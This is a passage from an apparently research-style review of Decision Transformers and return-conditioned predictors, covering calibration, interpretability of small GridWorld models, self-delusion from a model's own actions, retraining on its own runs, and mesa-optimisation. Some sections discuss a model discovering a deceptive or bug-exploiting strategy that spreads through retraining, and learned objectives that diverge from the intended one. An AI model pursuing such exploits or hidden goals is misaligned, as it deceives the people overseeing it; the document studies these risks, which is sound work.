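On HalfCheetah data that mix medium and expert runs, the new method cut the calibration error from 19.8 to 1.2. The robot ran faster when Yang and Zhang requested a higher return, so they could use the request to control its speed. Without retraining the model, they applied it to a task that penalises any difference between the robot's speed and a required speed. They tried 40 requests each for the highest and lowest speeds, then used linear interpolation to choose requests for the speeds in between. The model scored −142 on average, against −765 for a Decision Transformer treated the same way. Methods trained on the speed task itself scored between −274 and −39.

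Q-ALIGN DT may simulate its demonstrators when the requested return is low or middling, but it seems to do something else when the request is high. Trained on medium HalfCheetah data, it scored 65, far above the 43 that comes from cloning the same runs. Yang and Zhang prove that as the requested return grows without limit, the network chooses the action with the highest estimated value, provided that the value function is fixed and the data cover every action. The same network can therefore follow modest requests and maximise value when the request is extreme. A second loss trained the network to order its responses, so its good calibration is not evidence that prediction alone produces a faithful simulator.

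The repair also depends on a good value function. In one maze where reward comes only at the end, the correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.26, compared with 0.94 for the hopping robot. When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the value function after its initial training, robots given low targets often fell over in the first few steps and earned almost no reward.

### One target is usually enough

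At every step, a Decision Transformer receives the current target along with the earlier ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that all but the latest are redundant. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, so the earlier targets add only a list of past rewards. In the standard theory of decisions under incomplete information, those rewards add nothing about the present state that past observations and actions don't already reveal. On the nine-square board, for example, the targets 6, 7 and 8 show only that each move lost a point.

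In the Decoupled Decision Transformer, the transformer reads only the observations and actions. The latest target return then rescales and shifts the transformer's output, just before a small final network predicts the action. On nine robot datasets, this change raised the average score from 75.0 to 82.6.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra targets harm performance, but when they hid the earlier targets from the original design and changed nothing else, the average score hardly moved, from 75.0 to 75.3. This supports the claim that the earlier targets are unnecessary, but most of the new design's improvement must come from how it feeds in the latest target. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as environments where rewards carry information that the observations don't.

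In the decoupled model, the transformer processes the whole history without any information about the requested return, so it can't work out how to reach that particular return. It could still prepare actions suited to several returns for the final layers to choose from. In Maia-2, a chess model with adjustable skill, the internal state for a weak player likewise held most of the information needed for strong moves. However, the decoupled model's high scores when asked for high returns don't show how well it follows requests for low ones.

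### Rules inside a one-layer model

In a very small model, researchers can trace how the target return affects an action. Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), studied such a model in a grid with randomly moving obstacles and a goal square in a fixed corner. Hitting an obstacle or a wall ends the run with a return of −1. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with later arrivals earning less, and running out of time earns 0.

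The demonstrator was a program recorded while it learned the task, so its runs ranged from failures to quick successes. The model had one layer, and its only inputs were the current observation and the target return. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. Its behaviour changed with the target return.

| Target | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Walks into | Avoids |
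| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.90 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

At these three targets, the model usually earned roughly the return the user asked for. Between them, the calibration curve was S-shaped instead of straight. Bloom argued that this matters little, because returns between −1 and 0 never occurred in training and low positive returns were rare. To earn 0.3, the model would also have to arrive late by the right amount, which is hard when obstacles move at random. A commenter replied that random delays should average out over many runs. Bloom agreed that they might with unlimited data, and noted that a request for 0.3 tended to produce about 0.8, a much more common return in the records.

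The curve therefore looks more like three learned behaviours than a continuous scale of skill. Emmons and colleagues' robot network was similarly limited to two levels of skill.

When asked for a return of −1, the model avoids walls and hits obstacles, although a system that chose actions in order to earn −1 could simply walk into the nearest wall. A simulator might behave this way if the failed demonstrators mostly hit obstacles. Bloom and Colognese found a more mechanical cause. When there is a wall ahead, the part of the network that processes the observation strongly lowers the score for moving forward, before the target return has any influence.

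The experimenters then disabled parts of the network by replacing each part's output with its average. Two of the parts were *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. In this model, the target can affect the action only through attention heads. With the first head disabled and a target of −1, the model no longer avoided the goal square when approaching from above. With the second disabled and a target of 0.90, it walked into obstacles. When it approached the goal square from the left with a target of −1, it still avoided the square until they disabled a third part, the feedforward layer.

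The model relies on different parts to avoid the goal from above and from the left. If it had a single internal instruction to stay away from the goal, we might expect disabling that instruction to have the same effect from both directions. Bloom describes the model as learning rules that link a target and a feature of the observation to an action, such as "high target, obstacle ahead, don't move forward".

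The second head shows how such a rule can work. When the square ahead is empty, the head uses the target, and a high target makes moving forward more likely. When something is in the way, the head uses the observation instead, which makes moving forward less likely. The target affects which moves are likely, but nothing in this mechanism represents the return as an outcome to bring about.

Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. Bloom also simplified the network and tuned its training to make it easier to interpret, so larger models may work differently. The goal never moved or changed colour, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule depends on the goal itself or on something that always appears near it.

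### A longer task with two kinds of demonstrator

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, had three layers and took the last nine steps as input. In its task, an agent sees either a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and has to go to the matching object at the end. It earns a reward only for choosing correctly.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, all 24,000 training runs came from one program that had learned to solve the task. For a third of them, Bloom sampled the program's actions at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. The other two thirds used temperature 5, which makes unlikely actions much more common. An action that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes only about four times as likely. The runs therefore show a competent demonstrator and a noisy version of it.

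With a target of 0.90, MemoryDT follows a fixed routine of walking to the end of the corridor, turning towards the matching object and going forward. With a target of 0, it goes to the other object. Like the smaller model, it distinguishes success from failure but hasn't learned how the target relates to the time taken.

Bloom built an app that displays how the model ranks the possible moves while a person makes the actual ones. This showed that the routine is rigid. Once the agent has turned at the end of the corridor, the model almost always ranks going forward first, even if the person turned the agent in the direction the model had ranked lower. At this point the model looks more like a copier than a goal-directed agent or a simulator, because an agent trying to reach the matching object would turn back, and so should a faithful simulation of a demonstrator that went on to succeed.

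The exception is one of the four arrangements of objects, where the model does not clearly favour one direction when the target is 0.90. If it always takes its most likely action, it turns around, sees the first object again and then goes to the right place. This looks like deliberate information-gathering, but it could also be a habit from the training data. With a target of 0, the same model turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it already had much of the information that a second look would provide.

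The model also seems to start simulating the noisier demonstrator when a person takes it off the routine. At a target return of 0, it spreads probability much more widely across actions, including useless ones such as dropping an object it isn't carrying.

This is how a predictor should behave under Hubinger's test, since a strange move is evidence about which demonstrator is moving. Suppose the demonstrator has a two-thirds chance of being the noisy one, who makes each routine move with probability 0.5, while the competent one does so with probability 0.95. After four routine moves, the chance that the demonstrator is the noisy one falls to about 13%. If the next move is one that the noisy demonstrator makes 10% of the time and the competent one 1%, that chance rises to about 60%.

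The evidence for this shift is informal. Bloom calls the work unfinished and mostly a study of the model's behaviour, without a worked-out mechanism. A target of 0 is also some evidence that the demonstrator was the noisy one, which failed more often, so some of the spread may come from the target rather than the disturbance.

### Is there a destination inside?

Few later studies examine the internals of trajectory models. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that researchers have fewer tools for Decision Transformers than for language models, and mainly inspects which tokens the attention heads draw on. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds relatively little interpretability research in robotics. Other researchers have found look-ahead in larger game-playing networks, but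 neither of Bloom's studies reports any.

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), a follow-up by Bloom and Jay Bailey, describes the closest thing to a represented goal. They examined how the network encodes a key or a ball at each position where the agent might see the first object. One direction in this encoding separated keys from balls regardless of position. Bloom and Bailey call it the instruction feature because the first object determines where the agent should go.

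Adding decoy objects to the observation reversed the feature as effectively as swapping the real object. Editing the feature directly had the same effect. The decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same data, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

This partly meets the strongest definition of having a goal, in which changing an internal representation changes where the system heads. But the feature records which object the agent saw. With a target return of 0, the model sees the same object and walks to the other one, so the feature alone can't represent the destination. The network must combine it with the target return and the positions of the two objects to choose a turn.

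A set of rules could do that without representing a destination. One rule could be "key at the start, key on the left, high target, turn left". With two objects, two layouts and one important turn, a few such rules cover the whole task. An experimenter could test whether the model uses such rules or represents a destination by putting the matching object somewhere it had never been in training and then editing the feature. If the model found its way to the new position, and changed course to the other object after the edit, rules for turning left or right at the end of the corridor would no longer explain its behaviour.

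## When a predictor acts: false evidence from its own actions, and retraining on them

During training, every action in a trajectory model's input comes from a demonstrator. Once the model starts to act, the earlier actions in its input are its own. The input doesn't mark this difference, so the model infers the same things from its own actions as it would from a demonstrator's, and some of these inferences are false. This can happen even if the model is a perfect predictor and isn't conditioned on a high return.

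### Guesses that look like knowledge

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from a private source. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and profits every time. The records show the trades and the profits but not the private information. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that the expert buys half the time and that a profit always follows.

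Now suppose the model does the trading. It lacks the private information, so it buys with probability one half. After buying, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the expert's decision to buy was evidence that the stock would rise. But the model's own decision is not evidence about the stock, which is as likely to fall as to rise.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error an *auto-suggestive delusion*. They trace it to the difference between observing an action and intervening. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact and $a$ the action. Someone who watches a demonstrator act should update by Bayes' rule, but someone who picks the action without knowing $\theta$ learns nothing about $\theta$ from having picked it:

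$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from causal inference, marks an action that someone set from outside. In the trader example, observing a purchase raises the probability of a rise from one half to one, while making a purchase leaves it at one half. In both cases, what happens after the action is still evidence. A model should therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

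In the trading example, the delusion is harmless at first, since nobody without the private information could do better than chance, but it becomes harmful when later choices depend on it. If the model next had to decide whether to insure against a loss, it would decline, because the expert never needed insurance.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treated its own plays as observations settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs, while one that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

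Three runs are very few, but the probabilities show why the imitator gets stuck. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. If machine 3 is the best machine, the expert is six times as likely to play it as if another machine is best (0.6 against 0.1), and a loss on it is a third as likely (0.25 against 0.75). The imitator counts its own play as evidence of what the expert would choose, so it multiplies the two ratios and doubles its odds that machine 3, rather than any given rival, is the best, even though it lost. If it treats the play as an intervention, it drops the factor of six, and the loss cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

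Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models make the same mistake. A model asked who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell" if it hasn't learned the answer. Once the guess is part of the model's input, it looks like evidence that Maxwell is the author, because the people who wrote the training text usually knew the author when they named one. The model may then generate text defending the guess.

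The effect of the delusion depends on what the demonstrators knew that the model can't see. On the nine-square board, the position shows everything relevant, so there are no hidden facts for the model to infer wrongly from its own moves. When something important is hidden from the model, more demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the model already predicts the demonstrators correctly.

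Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done in that position. The model trains on the expert's action, but the game continues from the model's action, which carries no information about the hidden fact. This method requires an expert throughout training. A recording can't replace the expert because it doesn't show what the expert would have done after a different move.

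According to Douglas and colleagues, the model doesn't need the expert if it can act and observe the real outcomes. About half of its own purchases will lose money, and if engineers retrain it on those runs, it will learn those odds. But if the model also generated the outcomes, a simulated profit would follow every simulated purchase, and retraining would confirm the delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn of this for language models whose output ends up in the web text used to train later models.

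To test the remedy, Douglas and colleagues used a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The switches started in random positions, the player flipped one per turn, and the lock opened as soon as all the switches matched the code. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games could learn only the first ten positions of the code, but it also learned that the lock opens once a player has flipped the last few switches.

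The experimenters measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probabilities. This is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero if they match. After retraining on the model's own games, with their real outcomes, the divergence fell from 1.386 to 0.177.

After retraining, the model opened the lock in 17.1% of games, up slightly from 16.3%. A player who sets the first ten switches and then flips each of the other five once tries six of their 32 possible settings, and so opens the lock 19% of the time. Both versions of the model did slightly worse. Retraining seems to have corrected the model's forecasts without making it much more persistent. Most of its skill came from the demonstrations, since a network trained only on random flips opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

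### Choosing as if someone else will finish the game

Besides hidden information, another source of trouble is that a demonstrator's early moves are evidence of its skill, and therefore of its later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart card three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other cards are. Any other sequence loses.

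Suppose the demonstrators choose every card at random. In 80 games, they will typically open with a heart in 40 and win 20 of those. They will open with a diamond in the other 40 and win only the ten in which they play three diamonds. Ten of the 30 wins therefore open with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning plays a diamond first with probability 1/3.

After opening with a diamond, the model always plays two more diamonds, because no other continuation ever won. It would therefore win every game it opened with a diamond, but it wins only half of those it opens with a heart. It still prefers to open with a heart, because most demonstrators who opened with a diamond chose later cards that lost the game. The model chooses its first card as if a typical demonstrator, rather than the model itself, would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

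The remedy is again to retrain the model on its own games. Suppose the model plays 30 games. It opens 10 with a diamond and wins them all, and opens 20 with a heart and wins 10. The wins are now split equally between the two openings, so a model trained on them opens with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because that opening wins twice as often.

| Player | Diamond first | Wins |
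|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrators | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Nobody shows the model better play. It improves because its own play replaces the demonstrators' mistakes on the second and third cards, so the records reflect what a diamond is worth when the model is playing.

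For a single choice, the effect of $k$ rounds of conditioning on success is

$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\;p(\text{success}\mid a)^k$$

where $\pi_0$ is the demonstrators' policy. As $k$ grows, the action most likely to succeed takes over, however unpopular it was at first. Douglas and colleagues extend this to games of several steps. Their theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of success. It assumes the following:

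- The game has a fixed starting state, a limited number of steps, and finitely many states and actions.
- The only reward is success or failure, which depends on the last state and action.
- The demonstrators have some chance of taking every action in every state.
- Each round of training learns the exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data.

The proof works backwards from the last choice, which improves no matter what the player did earlier. Once the later choices have nearly settled, the same multiplication selects the best earlier choices.

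The theorem holds even when outcomes are random, because each round of retraining makes actions that succeed more often more likely relative to the others. In the earlier example, two actions return 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only a tenth of the demonstrators took the better one. A model conditioned on a return of 1 took it half the time. One retraining raises that to 90%, and another to about 99%. But the user still has to pick the right event to condition on. If the alternatives are a guaranteed return of 0.9 and a small chance of 1, retraining on returns of exactly 1 only reinforces the choice to gamble.

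A similar theorem applies to reward-weighted regression, a method in which a program repeatedly trains on its own runs and weights each run according to its return. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method reaches the best policy if no neural network has to approximate the probabilities. Keeping only the successful runs is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0.

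Many practical methods keep all the runs and label each with what it achieved. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods also find optimal policies when the environment is deterministic, and nearly optimal ones when it is close to deterministic. In more random environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can abruptly change how often the policy reaches its goals. The proof also leaves out errors from approximation and limited data, which are large in practice.

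Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe with a real network. They trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and trained it on 10,000 of the resulting games. Then they repeated the process. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Model moving first | Score when asked to win | Score with no request |
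|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.5725 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.725 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.7675 |

The player the model simulates *by default* also improved (last column), because the model's own attempts to win had changed what typical play looked like in its training data. The model also improved as second player, a role that did not appear in the retraining games, but only when asked to win (from 0.615 to 0.6825). These scores are still modest, since a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe.

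Incoherence should disappear in the limit. Douglas and colleagues define it as

$$\kappa(\pi)=\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid s,\text{success})\,\big\|\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)$$

which is zero when asking for success no longer changes what the model does. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a version of this measure went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which promises a fall only eventually. Even in the card game, the incoherence of the first choice rises from 0.057 for the random players to 0.059 for the first conditioned model, before falling to 0.028 after three retrainings. But the experiment gives no evidence that the model was becoming more coherent, only that it was winning more.

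### Retraining robots on their own runs

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) applies this kind of retraining to simulated robots. The network first trains on recorded runs, and the best of those runs go into a store. The robot then makes a new run with a target of twice an expert's return. This run replaces the oldest one in the store, the network trains on the store for a while, and the cycle repeats.

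Before training on a run, the program replaces the target with the return the robot earned. If the target was 7,200 and the robot earned 2,000, the run becomes a demonstration of how to earn 2,000. When Zheng and colleagues left out this relabelling, the robot's progress soon stalled. They also force the network to keep some randomness in its actions, so the robot keeps trying new things.

After 200,000 steps of practice, the average score on eight datasets had risen by about six points. More than half of the total gain came from one dataset, where a hopping robot's score rose from 67 to 98.

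Retraining also changed how the hopping robot responded to requests. Before retraining, higher targets produced higher returns until the target reached about 0.85 on the scale Zheng and colleagues used. Afterwards, returns levelled off at a target of about 0.1, so almost any request produced the same good performance. Both a reward maximiser and a simulator whose records now contain only one kind of behaviour would respond this way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had concentrated on a single policy.

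The Online Decision Transformer does badly when it starts from poor data. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, explain why using a task that consists of choosing one number between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at 0, but all the recorded choices are close to −1 or 1, where it is low. The network has learned how the action varies with the requested return, but improving requires learning how the return varies with the action, and in particular that moving a little towards 0 increases it. In their experiment, the Online Decision Transformer never found the peak, while a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action found it quickly.

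The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the demonstrators try everything and that data are unlimited. In practice, retraining can only make successes more common if some have already happened, and data from robots acting at random contain hardly any.

Supervised retraining helped much less than reinforcement learning on robots that started from random data. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) reports that the Decision Transformer's average score rose from 12.7 before practice to 20.1 after supervised retraining on its own runs. Two methods that adjusted the same kind of network with reinforcement learning reached about 107. They needed several to tens of times more practice in the environment than supervised retraining did, but far fewer training updates.

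Luo and Zhu had to remove the relabelling to make this work. Their methods compare the network's current probability of taking an action with its probability when the robot took it, and changing the target in between makes that comparison wrong. Without relabelling, the number in the target slot no longer describes the run. Training reinforces actions that earn more reward given that number, whether or not the total matches the amount requested. "Predictor of recorded runs" then describes the network's origin better than its current training.

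### How fast a new trick would spread

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks asks whether retraining a model on its own runs could make it more capable while keeping the safety advantages of imitation. If people never knock over vases in the recorded runs, a model that imitates their best runs is unlikely to knock them over, even if the designers forgot to penalise doing so. But imitation also limits the model to roughly the level of the best people in its data, and retraining is meant to raise that limit. Marks presents the arguments as worth testing, with limited confidence in some of them.

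The system's behaviour depends heavily on which returns the program specifies. The program can keep specifying one fixed return that the user would be happy with. It can specify a return in, say, the top 5% of recent runs, which makes the system a *quantiliser*, the version Marks likes best. Or it can favour higher returns exponentially, which Marks considers much closer to an optimiser and finds more worrying.

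Marks expects new behaviour to spread slowly in a quantiliser, which would give people time to notice and correct it. If the model happens to find a deceptive strategy that earns a very high reward, that strategy will still be uncommon among high-scoring runs, so the model should rarely repeat it at first.

A rough calculation supports this only in part. Suppose one run in a thousand exploits a bug and gets the top score. The exploit is then one of the 50 runs in the top twentieth, and a faithful predictor of those runs will use it 2% of the time. Once new runs have filled the store, exploits make up 40% of the top twentieth, and after the next refill they make up all of it. If the predictor were asked for the top half instead, the exploit's share would only double with each refill, so it would take about ten refills to appear in every run.

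Marks also suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human runs. In this example, that reduces the exploit's growth from twentyfold to tenfold per refill, but the exploit still outscores the human runs and ends up filling the top twentieth. If the program always targets the highest return on record, a single exploit may be enough, because no other run has that return.

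Douglas and colleagues consider keeping the two errors on purpose. Developers could choose training data that lead a model to simulate agents who are wrong about what they control, or who expect to carry out long plans badly. That would limit what the model could do even if it knew a great deal. But the protection looks fragile, because in the card game the model goes from avoiding the best opening to preferring it after two rounds of ordinary practice.

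### Is winning now the model's goal?

Some writers think a return-conditioned predictor is already an agent, as the title of *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs* claims. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes how to build an agent by training a transformer on actions, states and rewards. It calls this agent an evidential decision theorist, which judges an action by what taking it is evidence for, and connects this with language models' trouble with causality.

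In the card game, that comparison is only partly right. An evidential reasoner who expected to play like the random demonstrators would give a diamond opening a one-in-four chance of winning and a heart opening a one-in-two chance. Like the model, this reasoner would be mistaken about who will play the later cards. But it would always open with a heart, whereas the model opens with a diamond a third of the time because it isn't maximising anything. An evidential reasoner who knew how it was going to play would open with a diamond. Retraining adds the equivalent information, about how the model itself plays, to the model's records.

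We can also apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, with winning as the goal. We consider only the first card and take the model's perfect play after a diamond as given. The first conditioned model looks like a player with a slight preference for losing, since it favours the worse opening. The score is 0 after one retraining and 0.19 after three, the same as for the mouse that goes towards its cheese four times in five. Retraining does give the model's behaviour a goal by this standard.

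Marks describes a link with reinforcement learning that makes the point more general. Suppose we take a demonstrator policy $\pi_0$ and multiply the probability of each run $\tau$ by $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R$ is the return. The resulting policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

which is the expected return minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrators. If we train on the new runs and tilt them in the same way again, the exponent becomes $2R$, and after $k$ rounds it is $kR$. That policy maximises the expected return with the penalty divided by $k$. At least in a predictable environment, then, each round of retraining on tilted predictions weakens the pull of the original data. There is no particular round at which imitation ends and optimisation begins.

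These results describe behaviour and don't settle whether the goal belongs to the network or to the training loop. Suppose someone changes the rules of the card game after training, so that three diamonds lose. A model with fixed weights that sees only the cards will keep playing diamonds. If retraining continues, hearts will start to win, and the model will eventually switch to them. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the loop of acting, selecting successes and retraining is goal-directed, while the network on its own may only be following a habit the loop produced.

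Even the loop can lose this ability. After 20 retrainings, the model opens with a heart about once in half a million games, so its games would hardly ever reveal that the rules had changed. Zheng and colleagues force randomness on their network, which helps prevent this and so helps keep the loop goal-directed.

The proof by Douglas and colleagues implies that a model can keep its demonstrators' habits even after perfect optimisation. If two actions in a one-step game are equally good, and the demonstrators chose one three times as often as the other, the retrained model keeps that three-to-one preference however long retraining continues. A leftover habit that serves no purpose is therefore evidence of where the model started, but it doesn't show that the model is still only predicting or that it lacks a goal.

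A more informative test would be to change what the moves do, without further training, and see whether the retrained network finds a new route. If it does, and it also goes for the high return when the user asks for a low one in situations its practice never covered, the own-goal hypothesis gains some support. The Online Decision Transformer's flat response is weaker evidence, because Zheng and colleagues measured it on the task the robot had practised.

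Kulveit and Hadshar describe a feedback loop that can form without anyone selecting for success. A language model might find a good way to explain a formula, people might repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model would train on them. Training would then reinforce whatever computation produced the explanation, because those papers and blogs would match its output. Kulveit and Hadshar say this can happen without the model wanting anything.

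Their loop favours outputs that make later text easier to predict, while the loop in the card game favours winning. Feedback from a model's own actions can therefore strengthen different tendencies, depending on which results are used in the next round of training. People choosing those results have good reason to pick successful ones. The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to prediction will be less capable and less valuable than systems that learn by acting. The robots that started from random data, for example, gained far more from reward than from predicting their own runs.

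## Mesa-optimisation: whether a predictor contains an optimiser

A chess program searches by trying out lines of play and keeping the best one, and its programmers know this because they wrote the search. Training might also produce a network that runs a search nobody wrote. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues named this possibility *mesa-optimisation* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

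*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

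Training a network is a search for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the *base optimiser* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimiser* (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion for its search is its *mesa-objective*. Engineers choose a trajectory model's base objective, which is accurate prediction, but not its mesa-objective, which can be any criterion that happened to work well during training.

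The two objectives can therefore differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward whether it searched for routes to doors or for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that searched for routes to red things would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

Inferring a goal from behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues' measure does, reveals only what Hubinger and colleagues call the *behavioural objective*. Even a bottle cap, which optimises nothing, has a behavioural objective, so a researcher has to look inside the network to find a mesa-objective.

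### Three kinds of search inside a predictor

A trajectory model could meet the definition in three ways, with very different consequences. An example of such a model would be a network that predicts the next move on the nine-square board.

- **Searching in order to predict.** The network tries several guesses about the rules or the player, keeps the guess that best fits the moves so far, and predicts from it. The search's objective is to fit the record.
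- **Simulating a searcher.** The network looks for a route to c3 because the player in the record is looking for one. If the input shows a player heading for a3, the same machinery looks for routes to a3, and if the player is a beginner, it has to miss some of them.
- **Searching for an end of its own.** The network looks for ways to reach c3 whoever is playing. It predicts well either because the recorded players wanted c3 too, or because predicting well helps it to reach c3 later.

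A search fits the own-goal hypothesis only if it serves a goal of the model's own. A search for the best-fitting explanation keeps the same objective across inputs, but that objective concerns how accurate the prediction is, not where the piece ends up.

### Does predicting an optimiser take optimisation?

One argument that predictors will become agents has three steps. First, predicting people who pursue goals requires optimisation. Second, training favours a compact, general search procedure rather than many separate habits. Third, once the network has such a procedure, it may acquire a goal that persists from one input to the next.

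Hubinger and colleagues support the first step by noting that people often act as optimisers. They suggest that a system that can reason about optimisation can probably reuse the same machinery to optimise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes the related argument that predicting a writer can take more ability than being that writer.

Yudkowsky gives examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. A web page that prints a hash before its text is easy to write but practically impossible to predict. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A person can spend an hour on a verse that GPT has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. Similarly, an actress who plays you on stage and can predict every mistake you will make isn't as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended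 up thinking the way people do.

Commenters mostly accepted that predicting text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but several objected to the rest. One pointed out that the title makes a claim about what GPTs *are*, while the examples only show what their training task demands. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) raises a similar objection more generally. It argues that a person is a predictor of the next sensation in whatever sense an AI is a next-token predictor, and that this tells us little about what either is doing when it solves a problem.

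The examples show that training would reward a network for inferring more than its demonstrators knew, but not that the network would do so by searching. Yudkowsky notes that predicting how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't require behaving like a handaxe, which is a reason to doubt that a predictor would copy a planner's search. Similarly, a network might predict planners by learning what their plans usually look like.

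So the first step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. To predict a skilled planner in unfamiliar situations, a network needs some method that usually gives the same answers as planning. On the nine-square board, a table with one entry per square would be enough. Chess has far too many positions for a table, but a network could still predict many of the planner's moves using rules of thumb.

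### When training would favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues support the second step with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits every time it runs costs $f(x)$ bits of training. Training spreads what is left over all $N$ situations, so each one gets

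$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and training uses 300 of them to produce a 20-bit search. With ten kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and 70 + 20 = 90 with it. With a hundred kinds, each gets 10 bits without the search and 7 + 20 = 27 with it. The search helps when situations are varied, because the network can apply all 20 bits to whichever situation it is in.

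A search algorithm can also be a short way to encode a complicated policy. Listing every turn through a long maze may take more space than a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours simple networks might therefore produce a maze solver even if it used only one maze.

There are also reasons to expect that a predictor won't contain an optimiser. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through small changes, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. Search also takes time to run, so Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for fast computation to disfavour mesa-optimisers, though they expect pressure for short descriptions to favour them. A language model is under both kinds of pressure, since it has a limited number of weights and a fixed number of layers for each token. Storing intermediate results makes search easier, so a model that writes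 out its reasoning is more likely to contain a mesa-optimiser.

Internet text is extremely varied, so according to the formula, language models should benefit from search. But Hubinger and colleagues call the formula's assumptions questionable, and nobody knows $f(x)$ for a real network.

### Optimisation steps inside a transformer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, found a search that helps a network to predict. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest version, a hidden rule multiplies each observation by a fixed matrix to produce the next one. A network that doesn't know the matrix can estimate it by finding the $\Phi$ that minimises

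$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

This is the total squared error that $\Phi$ would have made on the sequence so far.

With single numbers instead of vectors, the sequence might begin 8, 4, 2. *Gradient descent* starts with a guess for $\Phi$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. If the guess starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01, the first step raises the guess by 0.01 × (8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.4. The next two steps bring it to 0.48 and 0.496, close to the true value of 0.5. The prediction for the next number is then 0.992, and the right answer is 1.

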